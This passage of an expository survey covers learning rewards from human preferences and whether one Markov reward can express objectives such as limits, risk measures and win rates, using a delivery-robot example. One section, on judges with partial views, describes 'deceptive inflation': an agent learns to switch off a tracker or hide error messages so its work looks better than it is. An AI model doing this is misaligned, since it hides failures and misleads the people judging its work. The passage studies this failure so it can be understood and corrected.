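for all states and actions, with equality only for the actions that are optimal under $R$. This is the Bellman equation for $R'$, with $\Psi$ as its optimal value.

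The result depends on people making mistakes at the right rate. People who never make mistakes give the same answers whether a blocked trip is as bad as 20 steps or 40, so it can be impossible to identify the best policy from their answers. Even under the Bradley-Terry model, people prefer a 20-step trip to a 5-step trip only about once in three million comparisons, so no realistic amount of data would show how bad a blocked trip is unless the designer also assumes something about the form of the reward, such as a fixed cost per step.

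The length of the clips also affects what preferences can determine. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change preferences between clips of equal length. Comparisons of two-second clips therefore can't determine the constant, even though it can make the slowest trip the best in a task that ends on arrival, as in the first section. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why researchers often make all episodes the same length, which makes the constant harmless. When each clip contains a single action, as in much language-model training, the comparisons don't determine the discount factor either.

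### What fails when the environment changes

An algorithm can also learn from people's choices of actions, using either demonstrations or answers about which action leads to better results on average. These choices depend on the reward only through its average over the next states, so a designer can't tell from them how the reward is divided among those states.

Suppose people judge the bridge by its average of 3.8 steps. Their answers fit the true costs of 2 for a clear trip and 20 for a blocked one, but they fit costs of 3 and 11 equally well, since $0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 11$ is also 3.8. If worse weather then blocks the bridge 20% of the time, the bridge averages 5.6 steps under the true costs, and the robot should take the road. Under the alternative costs it averages 4.6, so the robot keeps using the bridge.

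Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem can be arbitrarily bad. Wherever the transition probabilities have changed, for any choice of average rewards for the actions, some reward function produces those averages and still fits all the old data. Noisy comparisons of trajectories are safer because they distinguish clear trips from blocked ones. However, they do not determine the reward for anything that could not happen in the training environment, such as a trip on a ferry that has just started running.

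### Do people add up rewards?

The results about trajectories assume that people compare clips by the sum of the rewards within each one. Knox and colleagues give a counterexample in which one clip ends just before a speeding car hits a brick wall, and another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum because the scrape is penalized and the speeding car has not yet hit anything, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

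Their alternative uses the *regret* of a clip, which measures how far its actions fall short of the best ones:

$$\text{regret}(\tau) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

$Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. The probability of preferring clip $\tau_1$ to clip $\tau_2$ is $\sigma(\text{regret}(\tau_2) - \text{regret}(\tau_1))$. A simpler version of regret is the best expected return from the start of the clip, minus the clip's rewards and the value of its last state. The two versions are equal when nothing is random.

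They can disagree sharply when something is. One example is the first two steps of a trip by road and of a blocked trip over the bridge.

| What people compare | Chance of preferring the road clip |
|---|---|
| Rewards within the clip | 50% |
| Rewards within the clip and the value of its last state | Over 99.9% |
| Quality of the decisions (regret) | 23% |

Both clips have a cost of 2, but the road clip ends 3 steps from the customer and the bridge clip ends 18 steps away. Someone who judges the clips by the decisions made in them still prefers the bridge clip, because the bridge was the right choice and the blockage was bad luck.

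Knox and colleagues tested the models on people recruited online, who learned a driving game with known rewards, stated in dollars, and then compared short clips of it. After the researchers removed participants who had misunderstood the game, 1,812 answers from 50 people remained. The regret model predicted people's answers better than the summed-reward model, but neither predicted them well. On answers not used for fitting, the average loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret model typically assigned a probability of about 57% to the answer a person chose, compared with 54% for the summed-reward model and 50% for guessing.

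When there were few answers, the regret model also led to good policies more often than the summed-reward model. With more data, both models came close to the best possible score. The researchers had collected some of the answers specifically to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than random driving without those answers. The game had no random transitions, so the experiment can't show whether people judge decisions or outcomes.

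The learned reward depends on the assumed model of preferences. Suppose people judge the decision to take a route, so they prefer a bridge trip to a road trip 77% of the time, whether or not the bridge was blocked. A designer who assumes that people compare summed rewards, and fits a score to each kind of trip, will score blocked and clear bridge trips equally, at 1.2 more than a road trip. The regret model can explain the same answers with a penalty of 1 per step. Both rewards favour the bridge. As *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) notes, fitting summed rewards to such answers recovers roughly how much worse each action is than the best one, and maximising that still gives an optimal policy. But if the bridge is later blocked 20% of the time, only the per-step penalty leads the robot to switch to the road. Both rewards fit the regret model, so the designer still has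 to assume that every step carries the same penalty.

The opposite mistake, using the regret model when people judge outcomes, can lead to choosing the wrong route immediately, as DPO did when a blocked trip took 40 steps. People who judge outcomes prefer bridge trips 85.7% of the time. Under the regret model, that preference implies that the bridge is better by about 1.8 steps, when it is worse by 0.8.

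Regret also assumes that people can recognise the best action, which is doubtful in tasks where they need a machine's help. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a compromise in which people only need to understand what the policy they are judging is likely to do next. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares whole trajectories instead of clips, although this makes it harder to tell which steps people liked. Summed reward and regret predict the same answers if nothing is random and both trajectories start in the same state and run to the end. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies regret to language models and derives a training method that resembles DPO.

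### Pooling people who disagree

A designer usually combines answers from many people. Suppose 60% of them value response A at 1 and B at 0, while 40% value A at 0 and B at 5. If everyone picks the response they value more, A wins 60% of comparisons and gets the higher learned score. But B has the higher average value, 2.0 compared with 0.6 for A.

If the minority valued B at only 0.5, everyone would still give the same answers, but A would have the higher average. No algorithm can distinguish these cases using only the answers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove this in general for people who always choose what they value more. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from wealthy families and would rather not read about grants for poor students. Training on these users' comparisons makes the chatbot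 mention the grants less, which helps the majority slightly and harms the minority a lot.

They also prove that when people compare all pairs equally often, the standard method, a Bradley-Terry fit, ranks the options by their *Borda count*, the average probability of winning against the others. With two options this is a majority vote, but with more, the ranking of A and B can depend on a third option. Suppose 60% of people rank A first, B second and C third, and 40% rank B first, C second and A third. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, averaging 70%, so B scores highest although most people prefer A. The majority could put A first by pretending to prefer C to B.

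The Borda count agrees with the average value when people's deviations from the average follow the same random distribution for every option. They are also more likely to agree if people choose less consistently when they care less. In the first example, if each person follows the Bradley-Terry model, the majority picks A only 73% of the time while the minority picks B almost always, so B wins 56% of comparisons. But this result depends on how random people's choices are. If all the values were three times as large, people would choose more consistently and A would win 57%.

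Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score, so that disagreement becomes visible. They tested this on a dataset in which half the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, but the model wasn't told which. For *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, a standard reward model preferred the harmful response 25.1% of the time. One of their models did so 32.1% of the time when it used the average score, but 13.4% when it used the lowest 1% of the distribution. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2% either way, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

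Even a designer who knows each group's answers is limited in how to combine them. Comparisons determine each group's rewards only up to an added constant. Adding a different constant to each group's rewards doesn't change which policy has the best weighted average, but it can change which policy is best for the worst-off group. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that weighted sums of this kind are the only combinations that give the same best policy for every set of rewards consistent with the data.

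### Maximising the win rate

A designer can avoid rewards altogether and maximise the *win rate*, the probability that people prefer the policy's result to a rival's:

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi,\;\tau'\sim\pi'}\big[P(\tau \succ \tau')\big].$$

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that any sound evaluation of a model from comparisons must rise with the probability that people prefer the model's response, and must weight each prompt, response and rival response by how often it occurs. They prove that every such evaluation has the form $\mathbb{E}[h(P(\tau \succ \tau'))]$ for some increasing function $h$.

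The choice of $h$ matters, however. If people always prefer the shorter trip, the bridge beats the road in 90% of comparisons, so the plain win rate, with $h(p) = p$, is the same no matter how long a blocked trip takes. If people instead follow the Bradley-Terry model and $h$ is the log-odds $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the result is exactly the difference in expected steps.

| Length of a blocked trip | Win rate, people always consistent | Win rate, Bradley-Terry | Average log-odds, Bradley-Terry |
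|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 90% | 85.7% | $0.9 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 15 = 1.2$ |
| 40 steps | 90% | 85.7% | $0.9 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 35 = -0.8$ |

The theorem allows both, so it doesn't settle whether to count wins or to measure their size.

One argument for counting wins is that the designer can estimate the win rate directly from people's answers. The log-odds for a blocked trip depend on answers that people almost never give, so in practice the number comes from the model rather than the data. A few people who have extreme tastes, or exaggerate them, also can't dominate a win rate. The bridge is also a difficult case because the robot can't choose whether it is blocked, whereas a language model chooses its own response. If people follow the Bradley-Terry model, the response with the highest reward then also has the highest win rate against any rival, so every $h$ leads to the same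 best policy.

A penalty for moving away from a reference model can bring the disagreement back. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three responses whose rewards are 0, $\ln 9$ and $\ln 2$. If a policy must give the first response exactly twice as often as the second, mixing only those two earns the highest average reward, 0.73. Always giving the third earns 0.69 but wins 50 out of 99 comparisons against the mixture. A strong penalty can enforce nearly the same restriction.

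In Zhang and Ranganath's experiments, methods that optimise a win rate did worse than the theory suggests because they are hard to train. Training success predicted the results better than the choice of win-rate objective did. DPO is easier to train, but its loss can improve while the win rate gets worse. Zhang and Ranganath therefore recommend measuring the win rate during DPO training and keeping the version of the model with the highest one.

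### When preferences form a cycle

A policy's win rate is measured against another policy, and the choice of opponent can determine which policy looks best. Munos and colleagues give a set of numbers that can be read as trip lengths on three routes, with each length equally likely.

| Route | Possible steps | Average | Shorter more often than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 4 or 9 | 5 | Route 3 |
| 2 | 1, 6 or 8 | 5 | Route 1 |
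| 3 | 3, 5 or 7 | 5 | Route 2 |

Each win has a probability of 5/9. One person who always prefers the shorter trip therefore produces a cycle, which no set of scores can reproduce, even though that person's taste is consistent. Groups can produce cycles too. If three people rank three responses from best to worst as 3, 1, 2, then 2, 3, 1, and then 1, 2, 3, two of the three people prefer response 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1.

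Munos and colleagues instead look for a policy that does well against its strongest rival:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

This is a *Nash equilibrium* of a game between two policies, a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, some policy, possibly one that chooses at random, wins at least half the time against every rival. For the three routes, that policy takes each with probability one third. In the original delivery, it always takes the bridge, so this objective, like any other win-rate objective, doesn't account for the length of a blocked trip.

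*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits Wang and colleagues with first studying this objective for learning from comparisons between trajectories. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that a KL penalty on both players makes the equilibrium unique. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the same game to models that generate images.

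The equilibrium also changes smoothly as the population changes. Munos and colleagues describe three groups of nearly equal size whose preferences form a cycle. A tiny change in the size of one group makes the learned-reward policy switch completely from one response to another, while the equilibrium still gives each response about a third of the time. They consider this fairer to a divided population, although the response each user gets depends partly on chance.

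A stronger argument concerns average value. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each person values every response between 0 and 1 and chooses between responses according to their own Bradley-Terry model. In this model, $\beta$ multiplies the differences in value, so a larger $\beta$ means more consistent choices. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value the method achieves. The table gives the leading terms of the distortion for large $\beta$ and unlimited data.

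| Method | No KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | $\beta/2$ | $\beta/2$ |
| Learned reward, or DPO | Between $\beta$ and order $\beta^2$ | At least exponential in $\beta$ |

If each person answers only one question, no method can guarantee a ratio below $\beta/2$ between the best possible average value and the average value it achieves. With $\beta = 10$, even the best method may achieve only a fifth of the possible average value. The win rate, which ignores how strongly people feel about each comparison, has the better worst-case guarantee for average value. That guarantee applies to a policy that can choose its responses freely or within a KL limit, so it does not cover the robot on the bridge, which can do neither.

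### Judges who see only part of a trip

A person may also judge a trajectory without seeing all of it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, assume that the judge sees an observation $o(\tau)$, forms a belief $B$ about what happened, and compares expected returns under that belief. Standard training treats the judge as fully informed. If the observation depends only on the trajectory, without noise, training therefore learns

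$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = \sum_{\tau'} B\big(\tau' \mid o(\tau)\big)\, G(\tau'),$$

which measures how good the trajectory looks.

Suppose customers follow the robot on a tracker that it can switch off, and they assume an unseen trip takes 5 steps. Under the learned objective, the robot should take the bridge and switch off the tracker if the bridge is blocked. Its trips then appear to average $0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 5 = 2.3$ steps. If a blocked trip takes 40 steps, the true average is 5.8, and the robot should have taken the road. Unlike a faulty step counter, customers guess the length of trips they can't see, so the robot gains by hiding a trip whenever their guess is too low.

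Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The opposite failure is *overjustification*, in which the agent accepts a worse result in order to look better. If customers never saw the tracker and assumed that every trip took 6 steps, the robot might spend 2 extra steps proving that a 2-step trip had been quick. Customers would then believe the trip took 4 steps instead of 6, but it would actually take 4 instead of 2. Lang and colleagues prove that when observations contain no noise and the learned objective leads to a policy that isn't truly optimal, the policy shows at least one of these failures. In their main example, an assistant that installs software learns to hide error messages because the user takes silence as a good sign.

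The problem would disappear if the judge knew the agent's policy and reasoned perfectly, because the customer would then know that a silent tracker means a blocked bridge. A designer who knows how judges form their beliefs can also correct for those beliefs, and Lang and colleagues found in small experiments that this can improve the policy. But the correction may not be enough. If silence always leaves customers imagining the same mixture of trips, the designer can learn only the average value of that mixture from their answers, and the best policy under one of the rewards that remain possible may be a bad policy under another.

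When an algorithm learns a reward from trajectories whose states it must infer, errors in its model of the environment carry over into the reward. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyses how this happens.

### Several criteria at once

Sometimes a person can't choose because one trip is faster and the other is safer. Most methods discard such answers, as Knox and colleagues did with "can't tell". Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, treat an inability to choose as evidence that criteria conflict. People may judge one trajectory better than another, worse, equal or incomparable, and the algorithm learns a separate reward for each of $d$ criteria.

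In their model, the probability of each answer is proportional to the exponential of a score. If $\delta$ lists the differences between the trajectories on each criterion, the scores are

$$\text{better: } \tfrac12\sum_i \delta_i, \qquad \text{worse: } -\tfrac12\sum_i \delta_i, \qquad \text{equal: } a, \qquad \text{incomparable: } c\sqrt{d}\,\text{std}(\delta) + b.$$

The standard deviation is large when the criteria point in different directions. With $a = 0.5$, $b = 0$ and $c = 1$, people call a trip better 88% of the time if it is better by 3 on both speed and safety. If it is better by 3 on speed and worse by 3 on safety, they call the two trips incomparable 95% of the time. Allowing "incomparable" as an answer makes the model harder to fit. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more criteria, no model that behaves sensibly for large differences has a convex loss, so training may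 stop at a solution that isn't the best. The designer must also know how many criteria there are, and the result is a set of reasonable compromises rather than one best policy.

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, ask people how they would trade one outcome against another. Their reward is a weighted sum of measurable outcomes, and only the ratios of the weights matter. To find how many steps a lost parcel is worth, the designer could ask whether someone would accept 50 extra steps to save one parcel, then ask about 75 if they say yes or 25 if they say no. Each answer halves the range, so six answers narrow 100 steps to less than 2. Because the trips are invented, the designer can ask about exactly the trade-off that is still in doubt. The method assumes that people answer consistently, and one wrong answer can permanently rule out the correct weights.

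Wrong answers matter even more when the designer cares about the worst cases. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, learn a reward from comparisons and then optimise the static CVaR of the return, with a risk level $\alpha$ that the designer sets. An adversary may reverse up to $C$ of the answers over $K$ episodes. With known transitions, the total loss compared with the best policy is at most of order

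$$\frac{m}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}} + \frac{mC}{\kappa\alpha},$$

apart from logarithmic factors and smaller terms, where $m$ is the number of reward parameters and $\kappa$ is the smallest slope of the preference curve. For the worst 10% of trips, the part of this bound that comes from reversed answers is 10 times as large as for the ordinary average, while the part that comes from limited data is only about 3 times as large. The reason is that CVaR can give a trip in the worst tenth, and any error about it, ten times the usual weight. Their algorithm therefore trusts an answer less when it concerns a kind of trip that the learner knows little about. In simulated attacks this consistently reduced the loss compared with giving every answer equal weight.

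## Can a single reward function express all these objectives?

A designer who fits a reward to people's comparisons assumes that some reward function describes what they want. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton stated a much more general assumption, the *reward hypothesis*, which is that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. If he is right, limits, risk measures and win rates can all be rewritten as rewards, and an algorithm that maximises reward can in principle pursue any goal.

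Every discounted problem can be rewritten as a goal problem, and an agent can minimise CVaR with an ordinary Bellman equation if it keeps track of its allowance. Other rewritings fail. For example, no penalty for lateness makes tossing a coin the delivery robot's only best policy. Whether a single reward function can express all these objectives depends on what counts as a goal and on how much of the past the reward may depend on.

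### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine that Alice has a task in mind and must convey it to a learning agent, Bob, by choosing a reward function. They consider three things that Alice might mean by a task:

- a set of acceptable policies, which should all score higher than every other policy
- an ordering of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked
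- an ordering of trajectories of a fixed length, for example "reach the goal within thirty steps, or at least get halfway within twenty".

For each kind, they prove that some task in some environment has no Markov reward that expresses it. Their main example has two states, left and right, and two actions, 1 and 2. Alice accepts a policy if it takes different actions in the two states.

To see why no reward works, suppose the agent's action doesn't affect which state comes next. Let $x_1$ be the discounted total the agent collects in the left state if it always takes action 1 there. Define $x_2$ similarly for action 2, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ for the right state. The acceptable policies are worth $x_1 + y_2$ and $x_2 + y_1$, and the unacceptable ones $x_1 + y_1$ and $x_2 + y_2$. Both pairs add up to the same number, so the acceptable policies can't both be worth more than both unacceptable ones.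 The same problem arises for a delivery robot that should inspect two routes by going out on one and coming back on the other.

Alice may be able to express more objectives if she lets the acceptable policies score differently. Suppose she accepts every policy except the one that takes action 2 in both states. Any reward that ties the three acceptable policies for first place also ties the fourth with them. But a reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2 ranks all three above the fourth, though the three don't all score the same.

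Abel and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for finite environments that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It computes the occupancy measures of the acceptable policies and of all policies that differ from one of them by a single action, then solves a linear program for the rewards. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share of such sets was larger when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They also prove that even when Alice can express a task in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them.

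### Five axioms

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works out exactly which preferences a Markov reward can express. It starts from a designer's preferences between probability distributions over finite histories of observations and actions, whatever environment produces them. The designer prefers one policy to another if, from some step onwards, the designer always prefers the distribution over histories that the first policy has produced so far.

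Four of their axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. Let A, B and C be distributions over histories.

- *Completeness*: the designer prefers A to B, prefers B to A, or is indifferent. "I can't compare them" is not an option.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. This rules out preference cycles.
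- *Independence*: the designer's preference between A and B stays the same if a coin toss might replace either of them with C.
- *Continuity*: if A is the best of the three and C the worst, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences satisfy these four axioms exactly when they rank all distributions over histories by the expected value of some utility function $u$ on histories. The designer can then define the reward at each step as the change in utility, but this reward may depend on the whole history.

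The fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, removes that dependence. Let $t$ be a single transition, and let $t \cdot A$ mean that $t$ happens first and A follows. For every $t$ there must be a number $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B, the designer is indifferent between these two lotteries:

$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot A) + \frac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \;\sim\; \frac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot B) + \frac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A.$$

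In terms of utility, this means $u(t\cdot A) - u(t\cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)]$. An earlier event can shrink the difference between two continuations, but it cannot enlarge or reverse it. For example, let $t$ be one step of waiting, $A$ a 2-step trip and $B$ a 20-step trip, with $\gamma(t) = 1$. One lottery then gives 3 or 20 steps with equal probability, and the other gives 21 or 2. Both average 11.5 steps, so a designer who cares about the expected number of steps is indifferent between them.

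The theorem of Bowling and colleagues is that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a Markov reward $r$ and a discount $\gamma$, both of which may vary with the transition, such that

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

for every history $h$, with $u = 0$ for the empty history. Half of the proof is short. If B is the empty history, the fifth axiom becomes $u(t\cdot A) - u(t) = \gamma(t)\,u(A)$, which is the required formula with $r(t) = u(t)$. The discount can vary as in Pitis's proposal, so preferences that fit a single constant $\gamma$ are a narrower class.

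Alice's two-state task breaks the fifth axiom. If she takes action 1 on the left, she wants action 2 on the right, but if she takes action 2 on the left, she wants action 1 on the right. Changing the first action reverses her preference for the second, and a non-negative $\gamma(t)$ can't produce this reversal.

Earlier, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, used an axiom called *memorylessness*, under which the past never affects how the agent ranks possible futures. It amounts to the fifth axiom without the requirement that $\gamma(t)$ be at most 1. That requirement matters for entropic risk. If the robot's utility for a trip of cost $C$ is $1 - e^{\beta C}$, one more step gives

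$$1 - e^{\beta(C+1)} = (1 - e^{\beta}) + e^{\beta}\,(1 - e^{\beta C}),$$

so a Markov reward works with a multiplier of $e^\beta$, which is above 1. At $\beta = 0.1$, the robot pays 0.105 for its first step and 10.5% more for each further one. Its expected total is then $-0.65$ by the road and $-0.84$ by the bridge, so it takes the road, as it did under entropic risk.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend memorylessness by arguing that if the present state contains everything relevant for predicting the future, it should also contain everything relevant for comparing futures. This doesn't obviously follow. Whether the robot reached the depot late doesn't help predict the rest of the trip, but it still matters to a customer with a deadline.

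### How a limit breaks independence

Many of the objectives in earlier sections violate independence. Bowling and colleagues give a small example with a constraint, in which an agent takes two actions in a row, each L or R, and collects two separate rewards.

| Actions | Total $r_1$ | Total $r_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

The objective is to maximise the expected total of $r_1$ while keeping the expected total of $r_2$ at zero or above. Any option that meets this limit is better than any that doesn't. Let A give RL or RR with equal probability, B always give LL, and C always give RR.

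| Option | Expected $r_1$ | Expected $r_2$ | Meets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| B | 1 | −1 | No |
| Half A, half C | 0.25 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Half B, half C | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |

A is better than B because B breaks the limit. When each is mixed equally with C, both mixtures meet the limit, and the one containing B earns more. The preference has reversed, so independence fails. No reward function can reproduce this ranking, even one that depends on the whole history, because the expected return of an equal mixture is the average of the expected returns of its parts.

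The same thing happens in the delivery with a 5% limit on lateness. The road is better than the bridge because the bridge is late 10% of the time. But if a fair coin sends the robot by road on half of the trips, the bridge becomes the better choice for the other half, since the overall chance of lateness is then exactly 5%.

Continuity fails too. An equal chance of LR and RR meets the limit but earns nothing, so it is worse than A and better than LR alone. Any mixture of A with even a little LR breaks the limit and is worse than that middle option, while A by itself is better, so no mixture is equally good. (The paper uses RR instead of LR as the worst option, which must be a slip, because RR meets the limit.)

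### Several rewards, curved utilities and abilities

Suppose a designer has $k$ reward functions and a rule for ranking policies by their expected returns $J_1, \dots, J_k$. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) use the occupancy measure to prove that if a single Markov reward produces the same ranking, then so does some weighted sum of the $k$ rewards.

1. Suppose reward $R$ ranks policies exactly as the rule does. Two policies with the same $J_1, \dots, J_k$ are equal under the rule, so they have the same expected return under $R$.
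2. All these returns are linear in the occupancy measure. Any change in the measure that leaves $J_1, \dots, J_k$ alone must therefore also leave the return under $R$ alone.
3. A linear function that stays constant whenever $k$ other linear functions do is a weighted sum of them, apart from a constant.

This excludes most of the interesting rules for combining objectives. Suppose a robot has time to serve only one of two customers, and the designer wants to maximise the smaller of their chances of service. Tossing a fair coin gives each customer a chance of 0.5, whereas always serving the same customer leaves the other with 0. A weighted sum can never rank the coin toss above both of the fixed choices. Lexicographic rules and limits can't be expressed as weighted sums either, except in degenerate cases. The multipliers of the Lagrangian are weights of this kind, so they can penalise violations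 of a limit but can't reproduce its ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate compare their theorem to a 1955 result by the economist John Harsanyi, in which a group's utility has to be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

Their second theorem concerns attitudes to risk. Economists usually model risk aversion by applying a concave function, such as a logarithm, to an outcome's value. Suppose two Markov rewards with the same constant discount of at least 0.5 order all conceivable sequences of states and actions alike. Then one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, so no second reward has a return equal to the logarithm, the square or the exponential of the first. (The growing charge for each step in the entropic example gets round this theorem because its multiplier exceeds 1.)

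"Conceivable" is a strong condition, since it includes sequences that the environment can't produce. If only one path leads to each state, as in the delivery example, the designer can encode any function of the return by placing the whole amount on the last step. A final charge equal to the square of the trip's length is 25 for the road and, on average, $0.9 \times 4 + 0.1 \times 400 = 43.6$ for the bridge, so the robot takes the road. But if the robot may reach the depot either on time or 4 steps late, the same last step ends trips of different lengths, and a single charge on that step can't equal the square of each length. The designer also has to know the environment in detail, and the reward won't carry over to another one.

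The same trade-off appears in what Skalse and Abate call *modal* tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does, such as "always be able to return to the start". In any one environment, the designer can list the states with no way back and penalise them. But no single Markov reward expresses such a task in every environment, unless the task doesn't really depend on what is possible.

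### What other formalisms can express

Subramani and colleagues proved, for each of the 289 ordered pairs of their 17 formalisms, whether the first can express every ranking of memoryless policies that the second can. Three of the formalisms that researchers use in practice are incomparable, meaning that none of them can express every ranking that another can.

A *reward machine* is a small automaton that changes state in response to events and determines which rewards apply. *Linear temporal logic* (LTL) builds formulas from words such as "next", "until", "always" and "eventually", and ranks policies by the probability that an endless trajectory satisfies the formula. The third formalism is the average reward per step. If the bridge is always clear and the robot may also wait at the depot, each formalism can express an objective for the delivery robot that the other two can't.

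| Formalism | A ranking that the other two can't express |
|---|---|
| Reward machine | For one round trip, road out and bridge back is best, bridge out and road back comes second, and using one route twice is worst |
| Temporal logic | Arrive eventually, however late, without ever using the bridge |
| Average reward | Rank three routes by deliveries per step in the long run, however long the robot waits before its first trip |

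A Markov reward can't express any of these rankings. Reward machines can express everything that Markov rewards can, so a ranking that no reward machine can express is also impossible for a Markov reward. The round trip is impossible for a Markov reward because it is the same problem as Alice's two-state task.

Temporal logic can't express the first and third rankings because a formula is either true or false of a trajectory, so when the policies and the environment are deterministic, it can sort policies into only two groups. Average reward can't express the first two rankings because it isn't affected by anything that stops mattering after a finite time, such as the route a parcel took before it arrived.

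Reward machines can't express the last two because their scores change smoothly with the policy. Suppose the robot waits at the depot and sets out with probability 0.001 at each step. It is certain to arrive eventually, so "arrive eventually" ranks it equal to a robot that leaves at once and far above one that never leaves. But with $\gamma = 0.9$ and the original bridge, its expected discounted arrival reward is only 0.007, close to the 0 it would get by never leaving. As the probability of setting out approaches zero, so does the discounted reward, but the probability of arriving stays at 1 and drops to 0 only if the probability of setting out is exactly zero.

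The most expressive formalisms let the designer order occupancy measures in any way, and Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimise these in general. Some of their positive results also rely on technicalities. For example, they prove that an arbitrary function of one discounted return can express any utility function on trajectories. They choose rewards that give every trajectory a different return, so the return's digits encode the entire trajectory, but no computer can store numbers precisely enough for this. The comparison between formalisms would also change for agents with memory. For example, a reward machine can distinguish a policy that always takes 5 steps from one that takes 5 on average, but an ordering of occupancy measures can't.

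### Objectives about how often the agent does something

Suppose the designer wants the delivery robot to keep using both routes so that it notices when conditions change. One way to state this is to maximise the entropy of its choice at the depot,

$$F(q) = -q\ln q - (1-q)\ln(1-q),$$

where $q$ is again the probability of taking the bridge. The maximum is at $q = 0.5$. Any fixed reward for the two routes gives a straight line in $q$, which can't be highest in the middle only.

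This is an example of a *concave utility* objective, meaning any concave function $F(\mu^\pi)$ of the occupancy measure. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) lists several others. An agent learning by imitation can minimise the squared distance between its occupancy measure and an expert's, and an agent exploring an unknown environment can maximise the entropy of the states it visits. Ordinary expected return is the special case in which $F$ is linear. In general, no fixed reward expresses a concave utility, and the best policy may have to choose actions at random.

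An agent can still learn such an objective from rewards if the rewards change during training. Lin and colleagues use the gradient of $F$ at the current occupancy measure as a temporary reward. If the robot takes the bridge 90% of the time, the entropy objective gives a temporary reward of $-0.89$ for the bridge and $1.30$ for the road, so the robot should use the road more. At $q = 0.5$ the two rewards are equal. The agent has to estimate how often it visits each state and action, which can require a lot of data in a large environment. For environments with a suitable linear structure, Lin and colleagues prove that the number of trajectories needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, apart from a controllable approximation error, grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, the same rate as for ordinary rewards.

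### Adding memory to the state

Defenders of the reward hypothesis can easily answer many of the counterexamples by adding information to the state. If the state records which route the robot took on the way out, a Markov reward can be higher when it comes back by the other one. In general, any preferences that satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms can be expressed by a Markov reward once the state contains the whole history, because the change in utility at each step then depends only on the latest transition. Bowling and colleagues add that the reward may use observations that only the designer has, so the agent can receive different rewards in situations that look the same to it.

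The number of histories is a larger problem. With two actions and two possible observations per step, there are about a trillion histories of 20 steps, and an agent that treats each one as a separate state can't apply what it learns from one to another. A short summary of the past is therefore much more useful than the full history. In their 2025 work on stock-augmented agents, Ávila Pires and colleagues strengthen the case for augmentation by showing that one running total is enough for a wide range of utilities.

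Adding memory to the state doesn't help, however, when an objective violates independence. Whatever the state contains, the expected return of a mixture of two policies is the average of their expected returns, so no reward function can rank a coin toss between two equally good policies above or below the policies themselves. Objectives with limits or entropy terms sometimes rank the coin toss above, and CVaR sometimes ranks it below.

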